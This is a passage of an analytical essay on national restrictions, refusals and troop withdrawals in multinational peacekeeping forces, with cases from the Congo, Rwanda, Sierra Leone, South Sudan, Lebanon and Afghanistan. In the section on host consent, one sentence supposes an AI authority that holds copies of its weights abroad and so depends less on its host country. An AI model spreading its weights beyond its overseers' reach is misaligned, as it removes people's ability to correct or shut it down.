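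The contingents' excuse was partly true. Thousands of displaced people had fled into the base, armed men were still threatening its perimeter, and many government soldiers stood on the road outside the main gate. Cammaert's team still blamed the chaotic and ineffective response on a lack of leadership among senior mission staff and on the confused command arrangements.

The summary includes no finding that any government ordered its contingent to refuse. One of the commanders may have called his government or guessed what it would want, but the inquiry offers no evidence of either. The team did recommend that the UN hold contributing countries accountable, along with commanders and individual peacekeepers, when troops fail to protect civilians. Ban dismissed the Kenyan force commander, and Kenya withdrew its troops in response.

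The failure in Juba is therefore poor evidence about national vetoes, because a mission with a single chain of command could have failed the same way if its senior leaders had defined the lines of authority just as badly.

### Limits announced in advance for Gaza

The international stabilization force for Gaza, which the Security Council authorised in November 2025, already faces national limits, though most of its troops have yet to arrive. Its goals include helping to deliver aid and train police, but also demilitarising the territory, AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Israel Clears Initial Peacekeeping Force Deployment in Gaza to Disarm Hamas* (2026).

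Indonesia planned to have 8,000 soldiers ready for the force by the end of June 2026. In February its foreign ministry published twelve conditions, reported in Felesteen's *إندونيسيا تحدد 12 شرطًا لمشاركة قواتها في غزة*. The troops would not fight or help disarm anyone, and would work only in a limited area of Gaza. They would deploy only if the Palestinian authorities consented. Indonesia could end its participation at any time if the force departed from these conditions.

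The ministry added that Indonesia's soldiers would remain under national command, according to 24 Chasa's *Индонезийските войски в Газа ще избягват бойни действия*. This could mean very little, since states already keep full command of the troops they contribute. If Indonesia meant that it would not hand over operational control either, the force's commander could only ask the Indonesian soldiers to act, not order them to.

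The conditions soon mattered. On 29 November Israel's caretaker government approved a first deployment, but under a narrower mandate than the Security Council's, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Indonesia awaits clarity on Israel deal for Gaza multinational force*. Three days later Indonesia's foreign minister said his government was waiting for clarity about the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia awaits clarity after Israel approves limited Gaza force mission, minister says* (2026). The next day the force's commander acknowledged that its task was to disarm Hamas, according to the Indonesian report *Komandan ISF Akui Bertugas Lucuti Hamas dan Jadi Rekan IDF* (Republika, 2026), which also described the force as unwilling to obstruct Israeli military action.

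Indonesia declared its limits early, unlike the contingents that surprised Bir in Mogadishu. But its 8,000 soldiers will not disarm anyone, so planners must find other troops who will, and those troops may have their own conditions. Indonesia's caution may keep its soldiers out of a disastrous fight, but it may also leave the force too weak to protect the civilians it was sent to protect.

### Refusing to attack and refusing to rescue

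Jackson's refusal at Pristina held soldiers back from a rash use of force, and Loi's in Mogadishu may have done the same. The caveats at Meymaneh and the inaction at Prizren and Terrain camp left people unprotected. The UN's reluctance in Bosnia spared peacekeepers from reprisals but exposed the people they were there to protect.

A rule that let governments keep their troops out of attacks but not out of rescues would be hard to apply, because a rescue can require an attack. A UN platoon on its way to Terrain camp might have had to fight the government soldiers on the road, and the Germans in Prizren might have had to shoot at a crowd. An officer who declines such an order can honestly describe it as reckless, and whoever reviews the decision later will know how things turned out, which the officer did not know when making it.

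Some evidence suggests that officers on the spot refuse orders more sensibly than ministries do in advance. Jackson knew what was happening on the airfield, while the officials who wrote the German caveat knew nothing about Meymaneh. But the contingent commanders at Juba are a counterexample, since they were all on the spot too, and these incidents are too few to settle the question.

These incidents are also a biased sample, since inquiries and memoirs deal mostly with occasions when something went wrong or nearly did. Clark regarded red cards as a normal part of multinational operations. Pilots usually have similar authority, and in 2011 British aircraft over Libya abandoned bombing runs because civilians were in the area. Decisions not to drop a bomb don't lead to commissions of inquiry. Suppose contingents refuse 100 orders, and 95 of the refusals are harmless or wise while five end in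 disaster. If investigators look only at the five, their reports will make refusal seem disastrous every time.

The sample probably misses most quiet obstruction too. American officials were convinced that French officers in Bosnia had warned Serbs about planned arrests of war criminals. The French government denied that this was its policy, but did not deny that it had happened.

The largest gap in the record is orders that were never given. A commander who expects a contingent to refuse may drop a reckless plan, or a justified rescue, before putting it on paper. An inquiry would find little evidence of either decision. If divided command does deter commanders from abusing their forces, most of its successes would be plans dropped this way.

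## When governments pulled their troops out

A government that has lost patience with an international commander can bring its soldiers home. Governments have done so repeatedly since 1960, and the forces they left have nearly always survived, even though withdrawal looks like the strongest way to remove a commander under divided command. If enough governments withdrew, the commander would have no troops left.

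A contributing country can recall its peacekeepers, the host country can withdraw its consent to the mission, or the Security Council can let the mission's usually time-limited mandate expire. Only the first depends on divided command, because the other two could end a mission even if the UN had its own army.

The table lists well-known examples of each, with approximate shares.

| Force | Who decided, and why | Share of the force | Notice | Replacements | Outcome |
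|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1960–61 | Contributors: Morocco, Indonesia, Guinea and others, over the UN's handling of Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba | A quarter | Weeks to a few months | India | Continued until 1964 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Contributor: Belgium, after soldiers murdered ten of its troops | A sixth | About a week | Nobody until the genocide was over | Shrank to a few hundred, grew again, closed in 1996 |
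| Sierra Leone, 2000–01 | Contributors: India and Jordan, after a dispute over the Indian force commander | Almost two-fifths | Several months | Bangladesh, Pakistan and others | Grew larger, closed in 2005 |
| Afghanistan (NATO), 2010 | Contributor: the Netherlands, after its government fell | Under 2% | Over two years for the planned date, five months for the final decision | United States and Australia | Continued until 2014 |
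| South Sudan, 2016 | Contributor: Kenya, over the dismissal of its general | A twelfth | None | Other contingents | Continued |
| Sinai, 1967 | Host: Egypt; India and Yugoslavia then moved to recall their troops | All | Two days | Nobody | Ended within five weeks |
| Mali, 2023 | Host: the military government | All | Six months | Nobody | Ended in December 2023 |
| Lebanon, 2026 | Security Council, under American pressure | All | Sixteen months | None agreed by early December 2026 | Operations due to stop on 31 December 2026 |

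### Exits that other governments made good

In the Congo, several governments withdrew their troops because they objected to how the UN was using its power. The UN had sent troops in July 1960, days after independence, when the army mutinied and the province of Katanga seceded. In September President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba, and UN officials closed the main airports and the capital's radio station. The officials said they wanted to prevent violence, but the closures hurt Lumumba more than Kasavubu, who could still broadcast from across the river. UN soldiers guarded Lumumba's house. When he slipped away in November and troops loyal to Colonel Joseph Mobutu caught him, the UN did not free him, and his enemies murdered him in January 1961.

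Governments that had sympathised with Lumumba announced in December that they would bring their contingents home. The force shrank from about 20,000 soldiers to fewer than 15,000. In February the Security Council authorised the mission to use force, as a last resort, to prevent civil war, and India then sent a brigade of nearly 5,000. The mission lasted another three years and ended Katanga's secession by force.

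The governments that withdrew their troops may have helped bring about the stronger mandate, though the news of the murder would probably have been enough. They also removed the soldiers most likely to object. A commander who meant to misuse a force would welcome the departure of such contingents, as long as others replaced them.

In Sierra Leone, Major General Vijay Jetley of India, who commanded the UN force, wrote a confidential memorandum accusing senior Nigerians in the mission of undermining it and profiting from the diamond trade. It reached the press in September 2000. Nigeria denied the charges and demanded his removal. India soon announced that it would withdraw its roughly 3,000 soldiers, although its officials played down the connection. Jordan followed with about 1,800, unhappy that Western armies were not sharing the risk. If Jetley was right, India's withdrawal left the mission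 with the people who were undermining it.

The UN had several months to find replacements, and Bangladesh and Pakistan sent thousands of soldiers during 2001. The force eventually reached about 17,500, several thousand more than before the dispute.

Replacements are often available because contributors have different reasons for taking part. Gowan (2015), in *Les contributeurs du maintien de la paix*, mentions money for the poorest, influence at the UN for rising powers, and a better image for armies with a history of repression. In mid-2015 Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Pakistan and Rwanda each had between 5,600 and 9,400 soldiers and police on UN missions. If one of them withdraws over a grievance, the others may not share it, and a government that wants the reimbursement may welcome the vacancy.

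The UN can still fail to find troops. In late 2008 and early 2009 the United States pushed for a new UN force in Somalia, and UN officials asked more than sixty states for troops. Very few were willing, so the United States backed a larger African Union force instead. Gowan calls governments' power over the supply and conduct of troops an "effective veto", but he also thinks the UN can usually scrape together forces even for dangerous missions. Somalia suggests that governments can prevent a force more easily than they can end one, since they only have to decline to send troops, whereas a mission they leave can continue if other states replace them.

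The Dutch exit from Afghanistan hardly tested NATO's ability to replace troops. The Netherlands had led the alliance's effort in Uruzgan province since 2006, with just under 2,000 soldiers, and decided in 2007 to give up the lead in 2010. When NATO asked the Dutch to stay on in a smaller role, the Labour Party refused and the coalition government collapsed. American and Australian troops took over in August 2010. The dispute was about promises made to Dutch voters, and nobody accused NATO's commanders of abusing their position.

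### Kenya's protest at a dismissal

Kenya withdrew its troops from the UN mission in South Sudan because the UN had tried to hold a commander to account. After the Juba inquiry, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon dismissed Lieutenant General Johnson Ondieki and invited Kenya to name his successor, but Kenya refused. Its foreign ministry complained that Ban had not formally consulted it, according to Sudan Tribune's *Kenya withdraws troops from South Sudan over dismissal of UNMISS commander* (2016). Panchol (2016) reported in *The UN-Kenya row* that Kenya would also stop supporting South Sudan's peace process.

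Kenya had grounds to object. Its ambassador said Ondieki had been in the job for three weeks when the fighting began and could not carry the full responsibility. The ambassador blamed everyone from headquarters to the field commanders. In VOA's *Kenya in Uproar After UN Blames General for S. Sudan Violence* (2016), he called the inquiry "an exercise in scapegoating", while a UN spokesman said its conclusion had not been preordained.

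Kenya said it would pull out its 1,000 soldiers immediately and cancelled its part in a planned Regional Protection Force of 4,000. Russia's deputy ambassador was too pessimistic when he told VOA that the whole structure was "in ruins", because Rwanda and Ethiopia supplied most of the new force's infantry from 2017, though late, and a Rwandan general took command of the mission. In early 2017, after talks with the new Secretary-General, António Guterres, Kenya announced that it would return. It does not seem to have sent another full battalion, and its later presence was mainly a few staff officers and police.

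Kenya's withdrawal did not get Ondieki reinstated. It may have made UN commanders harder to remove, though, by making later Secretaries-General more careful about dismissing a general whose country supplies a large contingent.

### Belgium's exit from Rwanda

The most damaging withdrawal was Belgium's from Rwanda in 1994, which the mission's enemies had planned for. In January an informant told General Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian commander of the UN force, that extremists meant to kill some Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would leave. On 7 April, as the genocide began, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian paratroopers who had been sent to protect the prime minister. Within a week Belgium told the UN it was leaving and pressed other governments to close the whole mission.

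Belgium supplied only about 440 of some 2,500 troops, but they were the best equipped. Belgian soldiers guarded about 2,000 people at a school in Kigali until 11 April, when they left to help evacuate foreigners. Militiamen then killed most of the people they left behind. Ten days later the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270, although Dallaire kept about 450, many of them Ghanaian. In May the Council authorised 5,500 troops, but most arrived after July, by which time a rebel army had ended the killing.

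Belgium's government had a duty to its soldiers, and it could reasonably doubt that a force with such a weak mandate could protect anyone. But by murdering ten of those soldiers, the extremists got the withdrawal that the informant said they wanted. If a government has the power to bring its people home, anyone willing to frighten that government can use that power against a lawful mission.

### What the exits achieved, and why they happened

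None of these five withdrawals ended a mission. Belgium's nearly did, but only because the Security Council responded by cutting the force further. The withdrawals from the Congo and Sierra Leone weakened those missions for some months. Kenya's delayed a new force, and the Netherlands' made very little military difference.

A better example of removal by one contributor may be the American departure from Somalia, which Clinton announced after the battle in Mogadishu in October 1993. Other Western contingents left around the same time. The UN carried on for another year, mainly with troops from Asia and Africa, before the Council closed the mission in March 1995. The United States could do this because its forces were so hard to replace and it was a permanent member of the Council.

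These withdrawals, like the best-known refusals of orders, were probably more dramatic than most. Governments often withdraw their troops at the end of an agreed tour, and few people outside the mission notice.

Only the Congo exits were clearly protests against how a mission's leaders had used their power, and even those governments were backing one side in Congolese politics. India's exit began with an allegation of misconduct but soon became a quarrel between two contributing countries. Belgium left because of casualties, the Netherlands because of a coalition dispute, and Kenya because of wounded pride.

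No UN commander has tried to keep a force for private ends, so we don't know how many governments would withdraw their troops if one did. Presumably more would withdraw, and faster, than did over Lumumba. But governments have withdrawn for many reasons unrelated to abuse, and those that stayed didn't necessarily see a withdrawal as a warning.

### When the host withdraws consent

Host governments have been more effective at getting UN troops out. On 16 May 1967 Egypt, under President Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the UN force to leave its posts on the border with Israel, where it had stood since the Suez Crisis. On 18 May Egypt asked for the whole force to leave. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied nearly half of its 3,400 soldiers, told Secretary-General U Thant that they would respect Egypt's wishes. Egyptian troops were already moving into UN positions, and U Thant agreed that evening to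 withdraw the force. War broke out on 5 June, before all the peacekeepers had left, and fifteen of them died in the fighting.

U Thant's critics pointed out that Egypt had promised in 1956 to exercise its rights over the force in good faith, and thought he should have stalled. The Indian and Yugoslav position made this much harder, because he would have been defying Egypt with half a force on Egyptian soil. The loss of those two contingents might not have ended the mission by itself, since the UN could have looked for replacements. But with Egypt opposed, there was nowhere to put them, because Israel refused U Thant's request to accept the force on its side of the line.

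The UN mission in Mali shows more plainly how a contributor withdrawing its troops differs from a host withdrawing its consent. In 2022 Britain, Germany, Sweden and Côte d'Ivoire decided to pull their troops out, and the mission continued. In June 2023 Mali's military government told the Security Council that it wanted the peacekeepers to leave without delay. The Council ended the mandate two weeks later, and the force of about 13,000 soldiers and police had left by the end of the year. The Council might legally have tried to keep the force there under its enforcement powers, but the force needed Malian roads and airspace, and no contributor wanted to fight the Malian army for access.

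UN troops do not always leave when a host government tells them to. In December 2010 President Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire ordered them out after refusing to accept that he had lost an election. The UN recognised his opponent as president, so it ignored the order, and the Security Council extended the mission.

A force commander can look for another battalion if one is withdrawn, but cannot replace a host country such as Mali. An AI authority with copies of its weights abroad might depend less on its host country.

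### How an expiring mandate changes the vote

The third route depends on the Security Council's voting rules. A substantive decision, such as extending a mission, needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If a mandate has an end date and the Council does not extend it, the mission closes on that date. One permanent member can therefore end a mission that the other fourteen members want to keep, by vetoing its renewal. Seven elected members could also block a renewal by abstaining.

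China vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia in 1999, after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN observer mission in Georgia in 2009, the year after Russia and Georgia fought a war. Neither government was mainly objecting to anything the mission's commanders had done.

When a mandate has no end date, the Security Council must vote to end the mission, so a permanent member can keep it in place with a veto. The Council set up the UN mission in Kosovo in 1999 for an initial year, after which it would continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and would like the mission to leave, but Russia can veto any decision to close it.

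Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this blocking power the "reverse veto", a term from the lawyer David Caron. The United States used it after the first Gulf War to keep UN sanctions on Iraq from being eased. Galbraith argues that an end date largely solves the problem, and so makes a doubtful permanent member more willing to approve a resolution. An end date also gives those who carry out a mandate a reason to listen to each permanent member, because they will want the mandate renewed.

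The pressure can be modest. When the mission in the Central African Republic was up for renewal in November 2025, the United States insisted on a lower limit on the mission's troops. The Security Council member drafting the renewal reduced the limit to the number already deployed, 14,046 soldiers and 2,999 police, according to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2025). The United States had apparently also wanted benchmarks for the mission's departure, but gave them up.

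An end date also lets contributors leave together, which the UN's withdrawal rules do not provide for. When a mandate expires, all contributors are free to go on the same day, and the UN stops looking for replacements.

### The force in Lebanon

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has been in the country's south since 1978. In August 2025 the Security Council extended its mandate "for a final time", until 31 December 2026. Lebanon had asked for an ordinary one-year extension, according to the resolution published in UN Peacekeeping's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025).

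The vote was unanimous, but many members were unhappy. According to the meeting record (United Nations, 2025), the United States said it would not support another extension. China's delegate regretted "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member". Britain was disappointed that the Council had not based the decision on evidence of the effects of withdrawal. For members who wanted the force to stay, sixteen more months were better than an American veto that might have closed it at once.

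Israel's ambassador complained that UNIFIL had failed to stop the armed movement Hezbollah from building an enormous arsenal near the force's positions. The American delegate stressed that the mission had always been meant to be interim. These are serious arguments, since a force that stays for 47 years without achieving its aim may give people false comfort. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026), UNIFIL's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, answers that his mandate is to support the Lebanese army and "not to disarm Hezbollah".

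The Council had expected the Lebanese army to take over. Then in March 2026 another war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah, and Israeli forces now occupy large parts of the south. About 11,000 people still live in villages inside the occupied area and depend on UNIFIL to escort the convoys that connect them to the rest of the country. Lebanon and France want to extend the mandate. An extension would need nine votes and no American veto. If the Council makes no decision, the withdrawal goes ahead as planned, a UNIFIL spokesman said in Yeni Şafak's *UN Council to decide UNIFIL future as 2026 mandate ends* (2026).

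By early December, the end date for UNIFIL's mandate had not changed. On 20 November the Council's members reaffirmed their support for UNIFIL but named no successor, according to Arab News' *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*. American officials have suggested a civilian force or a private contractor, and Lebanon opposes the contractor. A French draft resolution would confirm the end of the mandate but give UNIFIL extra tasks while it withdraws, such as helping the Lebanese army clear mines. عرب 48's *مسودة فرنسية لقرار أممي جديد تدمج اتفاق الإطار بالقرار 1701* (2026) reported on 3 December that Lebanon was seeking changes to the text.

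UNIFIL will end operations on 31 December, but its 7,500 troops will withdraw gradually, with about 1,000 expected to leave each month until September 2027 (UA.News, *UNIFIL to end Lebanon peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*, 2026). Most UNIFIL positions are in areas where Israeli forces are present and the Lebanese army is not, so some handovers may take place only on paper (Stracquadanio, *As UNIFIL winds down, Israeli presence in Lebanon complicates handover process*, 2026).

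For several months, thousands of armed foreign soldiers will be in Lebanon after their main mandate has expired. Nobody seriously fears that Abagnara will keep them there, since the governments of some 45 countries could still call their soldiers home. Expiry takes away a commander's legal authority, and the governments' control over their soldiers would make that loss effective if the commander refused to leave. Their power to withdraw may therefore be more useful for enforcing a decision to close a mission than for bringing that decision about.

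### Ending a mandate before its date

An end date fixed in advance cannot take account of what happens later, as events in Lebanon after March 2026 showed. Nor does it help if a commander begins to abuse a mandate with eleven months left. Galbraith describes an alternative, the "trigger termination", in which the Council lets someone else end all or part of a resolution early. Its designers have to choose who may trigger the termination, what that party must first find or believe, and how soon the termination takes effect.

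Her main example is the resolution that lifted UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council that it believed another was seriously breaking its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany gave this notice in August 2025. The UN restored the sanctions the next month, although Russia and China disputed the move's validity.

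Galbraith thinks the Council should use triggers more often, but should usually require more than one state to pull them. She also warns that if a mandate to use force ended sixty days after someone pulled the trigger, the states using that force might escalate sharply to reach their goals in time. A shorter delay would reduce this danger, but it would give a lawful mission less time to arrange protection for the people who depend on it.

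## Comparative studies of national restrictions

Some researchers and UN officials have compared many incidents or many countries, rather than studying single crises such as Meymaneh. Their results depend less on famous failures, so they give a better idea of how far governments direct the troops they have lent, and why some do it more than others.

### Attacks on civilians between 2010 and 2013

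The broadest study of UN missions is *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN's internal watchdog, the Office of Internal Oversight Services. It covers eight of the nine missions that then had a mandate to protect civilians. The evaluators held 170 interviews with mission staff, diplomats from contributing countries and others, and reviewed the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council for 2010 to 2013.

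Those reports described 507 incidents involving civilians. Missions reported an immediate response, political or military, to 101 of them, or 20 per cent. The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei (a small area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim), 26 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and under 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan. No mission reported doing anything during the ten deadliest attacks, each of which killed about 100 people or more.

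In most of the 406 cases, no peacekeepers were at the scene and none arrived before the attack ended, so the figure is not a count of refusals to help. A battalion 80 kilometres away without helicopters can fail to reach a massacre in time even if it has no national caveats. The count also leaves out attacks that never happened because peacekeepers were nearby. The evaluators thought this deterrent effect was enormous, though nobody could measure it.

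Peacekeepers' actions when they were present are better evidence of their orders. Peacekeepers sheltered people on their bases, escorted them to safety and supported local security forces, but they almost never used force. Only four missions reported ever firing a warning shot, and only three reported ever firing to kill.

One reason the evaluators gave was "a de facto dual line of command". People at every level told them that some contributing countries imposed written and unwritten caveats that in effect ruled out force. They also said commanders in the field routinely reported the mission's orders to their capitals, asked for advice, and followed it even when it conflicted with what the force commander wanted. Several commanders confirmed this, and their admissions are stronger evidence than the complaints of mission staff, who may have been glad to blame someone else.

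The officers still heeded their own government despite the transfer of authority. This is encouraging for a government that might one day need to stop an abusive commander, but the officers also heeded it during the mission's ordinary, lawful work.

Missions seldom recorded a unit's failure to carry out a force commander's order. The evaluators knew of no case in which a mission had reported such a failure to the Security Council, or even mentioned one in its routine reports to New York. Military staff reportedly preferred to keep "harmonious relations" with the contingents.

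### Other reasons for holding back

The evaluators put only part of the blame on national capitals. Members of the Security Council disagreed about how much force peacekeepers should use, and so did contributing countries, some of which thought peacekeepers should fire only in self-defense. Many people in the missions did not understand that they had to act when the host government would not. Missions also considered themselves outgunned and short of aircraft, and those in Darfur and South Sudan seemed to have ruled out force for that reason. Training and guidance gave soldiers little help with ambiguous situations, such as a fight between two armed groups with civilians in the way.

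In a confidential survey in 2013, soldiers also said they feared punishment, including court martial, being sent home, losing money and prosecution by the International Criminal Court. One interviewee said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction."

Sometimes the mission's own leaders kept its troops from fighting. When the M23 rebels took the Congolese city of Goma in late 2012, UN leaders argued that peacekeepers could act only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled. The mission's mandate to protect civilians would have allowed them to fight without the army.

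A change in the Congo a few months later suggests which causes mattered most. In March 2013 the Security Council authorised a new brigade in the mission to carry out "targeted offensive operations". The brigade fought, and the M23 surrendered that year. The evaluators inferred that a clear mandate matters most to a mission's willingness to use force, which would make dual command a lesser problem. But the brigade's soldiers were also new, and South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi had sent them knowing that they would have to fight. The mission's older contingents served under the same resolution, and many UN troops still believed that peacekeepers should not do enforcement. So the governments' willingness to let their troops fight may have mattered as much as the clear mandate.

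The peacekeeping department, which ran these missions, disputed the finding on command. It replied that such problems were "exceedingly rare" and that it settled them promptly by talking to the governments concerned. It also complained that the evaluators had defined force so narrowly that escorting civilians or securing an area did not count. That complaint is reasonable, and the evaluators acknowledged it. The claim that problems were rare is harder to accept, because the department relied on missions for its information and the missions were apparently not reporting refusals. The interviews don't establish a rate either, because they show that commanders took advice from home but not how often that advice decided a case.

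The department did win a concession on reporting to the Security Council. The evaluators had first proposed that headquarters raise with the government concerned every reported failure to follow orders on protecting civilians, and regularly report the outcomes to the Council. The department doubted that the Council was the right place for this. In the final version, headquarters still raises each case, but the Secretary-General "may consider" informing the Council when the matter is serious or systemic.

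OIOS later followed up on its recommendations in a *Triennial review of implementation of recommendations contained in the OIOS evaluation report*. It then made nine more, and labelled five of them critical, in an *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians*.

### Caveats the UN will accept

In 2014 Ban Ki-moon appointed an independent panel to review all UN peace operations, and it took a harder line on caveats than the department had. Its 2015 report distinguished between caveats that a government declares before its troops deploy and those that come to light afterwards. The panel recommended that the UN weigh declared caveats against the value of the contingent and decline the offer if they would hinder the mission. It said the UN should treat later ones as disobedience of a lawful command. Force commanders should report each failure to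 follow orders to New York, where officials would decide whether the contingent should stay.

The panel's rule would make surprises less common, and it leaves some room for conscience, since refusing an unlawful order would not break it. Its weakness is the penalty, because a government is unlikely to punish its soldiers for following its own instructions. The UN can send the contingent home, but it would then need a replacement, and the panel itself complained that the UN struggled to deploy enough troops.

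The problem remained ten years later. In *Managing Peace Operations*, a study for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Chen (2025) reports that in several cases the UN learned of a caveat only after the unit had arrived. He also describes a reason for inaction unrelated to orders from a capital. The UN pays governments a monthly sum for each major piece of equipment they bring, as long as it works. An armoured vehicle earns the full amount while parked in camp, but if it hits a mine on patrol, it earns nothing until someone repairs it. Governments therefore have a reason to bring a lot of equipment and use it sparingly.

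In 2013 the General Assembly agreed to pay a premium to units that perform well in dangerous conditions, which might have offset this. But according to Chen, missions have not asked for the premium in several years, probably because their commanders do not know it exists.

### Why some governments restrict their troops more than others

The UN studies treat contributing countries mostly as a group. In *Comparing Caveats* (2012), Saideman and Auerswald compared the countries that sent troops to NATO's force in Afghanistan between 2003 and 2009 to find out why governments differ in the restrictions they place on their troops. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers, including a former prime minister and two former commanders of the whole force. NATO generals had put the number of known caveats in Afghanistan at 50 to 80.

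The interviews suggest that the known caveats were only part of the problem. Governments usually notified NATO of their written restrictions, but were less open about unwritten ones. Some officers also avoided certain operations without being told to, because they expected a political backlash at home. These self-imposed restrictions, or "soft caveats", are particularly hard to study because there is no instruction for a researcher to find. They also suggest that a government can influence its troops without giving orders, as long as the officers care what it will think.

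National restrictions often fell between a ban and full discretion. The officer on the spot had to telephone the capital for permission to take part in an operation, and an answer might take an hour or a day.

Saideman and Auerswald start from principal-agent theory, which is about how a principal controls the agent to whom it delegates a task. Here the government is the principal, its contingent is the agent, and a caveat is a condition on the delegation. (Theorists have separate models for agents with several principals, which fit a soldier with two superiors better.) The theory explains how a principal can limit an agent's discretion, but not why Germany limited it more than Britain did. To explain that difference, Saideman and Auerswald look at who makes the decision in each country.

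Suppose one party in a coalition government wants to send 1,000 soldiers to fight the Taliban and the other would rather send none. They may agree to send the soldiers to a quiet province and forbid them to attack. If the province becomes dangerous, the first party cannot drop these caveats without the second party's consent, so the caveats tend to last. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, does not have to make such a bargain. That leader may still impose caveats but can lift them quickly.

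According to the paper, how such leaders act depends on their past experience. Some care mainly about whether the mission succeeds and let their officers choose the methods, while others care mainly about how their soldiers behave and control them closely.

The authors rated the restrictions of the 16 countries that had at least 500 soldiers in Afghanistan in December 2009.

| Type of government | Tight caveats | Medium | Loose |
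|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for at least part of the period | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark |
| President, single party or minority government | Romania, Spain | Australia | Britain, Poland, United States; Canada and France (both medium at first) |

The pattern fits the theory, but only narrowly. Turkey's coalition ended in 2002, before NATO took over the force. If Turkey moves to the lower row, three of seven coalition countries had tight caveats, against three of nine others. The difference is clearer among countries with loose caveats, where Denmark is the only coalition country and the other five are not coalitions. This is roughly what one should expect if coalitions nearly always impose conditions and single leaders vary. But a theory that allows single leaders to impose conditions or not is difficult to refute. The ratings are also partly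 a matter of judgement, based on press reports, interviews and a few documents, because many governments keep their rules secret.

Auerswald and Saideman drew on more than 250 interviews for their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, and reached the same main conclusion. They also found similar politics in NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya.

### Canada, France and Germany

Canada changed the most. In 2002 its commanders needed approval from home for any mission that risked harm to bystanders, so in practice they had to call whenever the battle group was to leave its base. In 2004 an answer could take 24 hours or longer, and the Canadian general who led NATO's brigade in Kabul sometimes had to find other troops while Ottawa deliberated. Another Canadian, General Rick Hillier, commanded the whole NATO force that year, but a Canadian colonel decided what the Canadian troops could do. The colonel turned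 Hillier down so often that he took to calling the Canadian battalion, CANBAT in NATO's shorthand, the "CAN'T BAT".

In 2005 Hillier became head of Canada's armed forces, and the restrictions largely ended. A general who led Canadian troops in heavy fighting the next year said he had to notify his superiors but no longer needed their permission.

Saideman and Auerswald trace the difference to Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death in 1993. The scandal led to the resignations of a defence minister and successive military chiefs, and the government disbanded the regiment involved. Hillier's predecessor, Ray Henault, later agreed that the scandal had influenced his decisions. Hillier and his staff had drawn their lessons from missions, above all in the Balkans, where tight rules had frustrated them.

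This is good evidence that individuals matter, but it fits poorly with the rest of the theory. Canada had a minority government from 2004, which needed other parties' votes and so should have had to bargain with them. The study attributes the lack of bargaining to an opposition too divided to impose conditions. That is plausible, but finding this explanation required a close look at Canada, and a reader who knew only the type of government would have guessed wrong.

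France is a simpler case, because its president decides. Jacques Chirac kept the regular French battalion in Kabul, where there was little fighting, while a small special forces unit fought in the south. After Nicolas Sarkozy took office in 2007, he moved a battalion to a more dangerous area in the east and let French training teams follow their Afghan units around the country. Paris still had to approve each move, and several Canadian officers said this made one team and its Afghan unit arrive about a day late after a mass prison escape in 2008.

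The French change fits the claim about presidents better than the claim about personal experience, because it reflected the presidents' diplomatic aims rather than lessons from an earlier war. According to the study itself, Chirac had fallen out with the United States over Iraq and wanted a larger role for the European Union, while Sarkozy wanted more influence in NATO.

Germany fits the theory best. Its parliament had to approve the Afghan deployment every year, and governments tried to secure as broad a majority as possible. The mandates largely confined German troops to the north. Until 2009 they could use lethal force only against an ongoing or imminent attack, so they could not fire at retreating fighters. When an Afghan battalion went to fight in the south, its German trainers stayed behind.

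In April 2009, as violence in the north grew, the German defence minister removed some of the limits on offensive operations. Members of the parliamentary defence committee apparently did not find out until July. If so, the executive loosened a restriction by bypassing the process that had produced it.

### Threat, opinion and culture

The threat of terrorism does not seem to explain how much freedom governments gave their troops. Spain kept tight restrictions after bombers killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004, while Poland, which had suffered no such attack, kept loose ones. Saideman and Auerswald also compared restrictions with public opinion. Average support for the mission was 21 per cent in Poland and 35 per cent in Britain, both of which had loose restrictions, and 38 per cent in Germany, which had tight ones. But none of the countries with relatively high support had tight restrictions,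 so opinion may matter somewhat.

A third explanation is national culture, such as German pacifism after the Second World War. The authors accept that culture plays some part, but point out that cultures change slowly, while Canada's policy changed within a year or so.

With 16 countries, these comparisons can rule out only a very simple version of each rival explanation. They also leave out geography. A cautious government would prefer a quiet province, where its troops would have less reason to fight whatever their rules allowed.

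### What the caveats cost

*Fighting Against Allies* (Kingsley 2014), a doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, examines how the caveats affected the Afghan mission. With the help of American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, Kingsley counted more than 200 caveats between 2002 and 2012. They constrained about a quarter of the force throughout, even as its size changed, so the restricted contingents must have grown along with the others.

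Her total is much higher than the generals' 50 to 80, but she counted caveats over a decade, while they were describing those in force at one time. Neither number is a good measure of severity, because a ban on working with a certain ally and a ban on leaving the north each count as one caveat, although the second might prevent 4,000 soldiers from being used elsewhere.

Kingsley judges the caveats by their effect on "unity of effort", the principle that all parts of a force should work towards the same end. She concludes that they delayed the mission, divided the allies and helped the insurgents. The cases from Canada and France make the delays plausible, but it is less clear what NATO would have had without caveats. If Germany would otherwise have sent 4,000 soldiers who could go anywhere, NATO lost a great deal by having them confined to the north. But Germany might have sent no soldiers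 at all without the caveat, and the Dutch exit showed that this was a real possibility.

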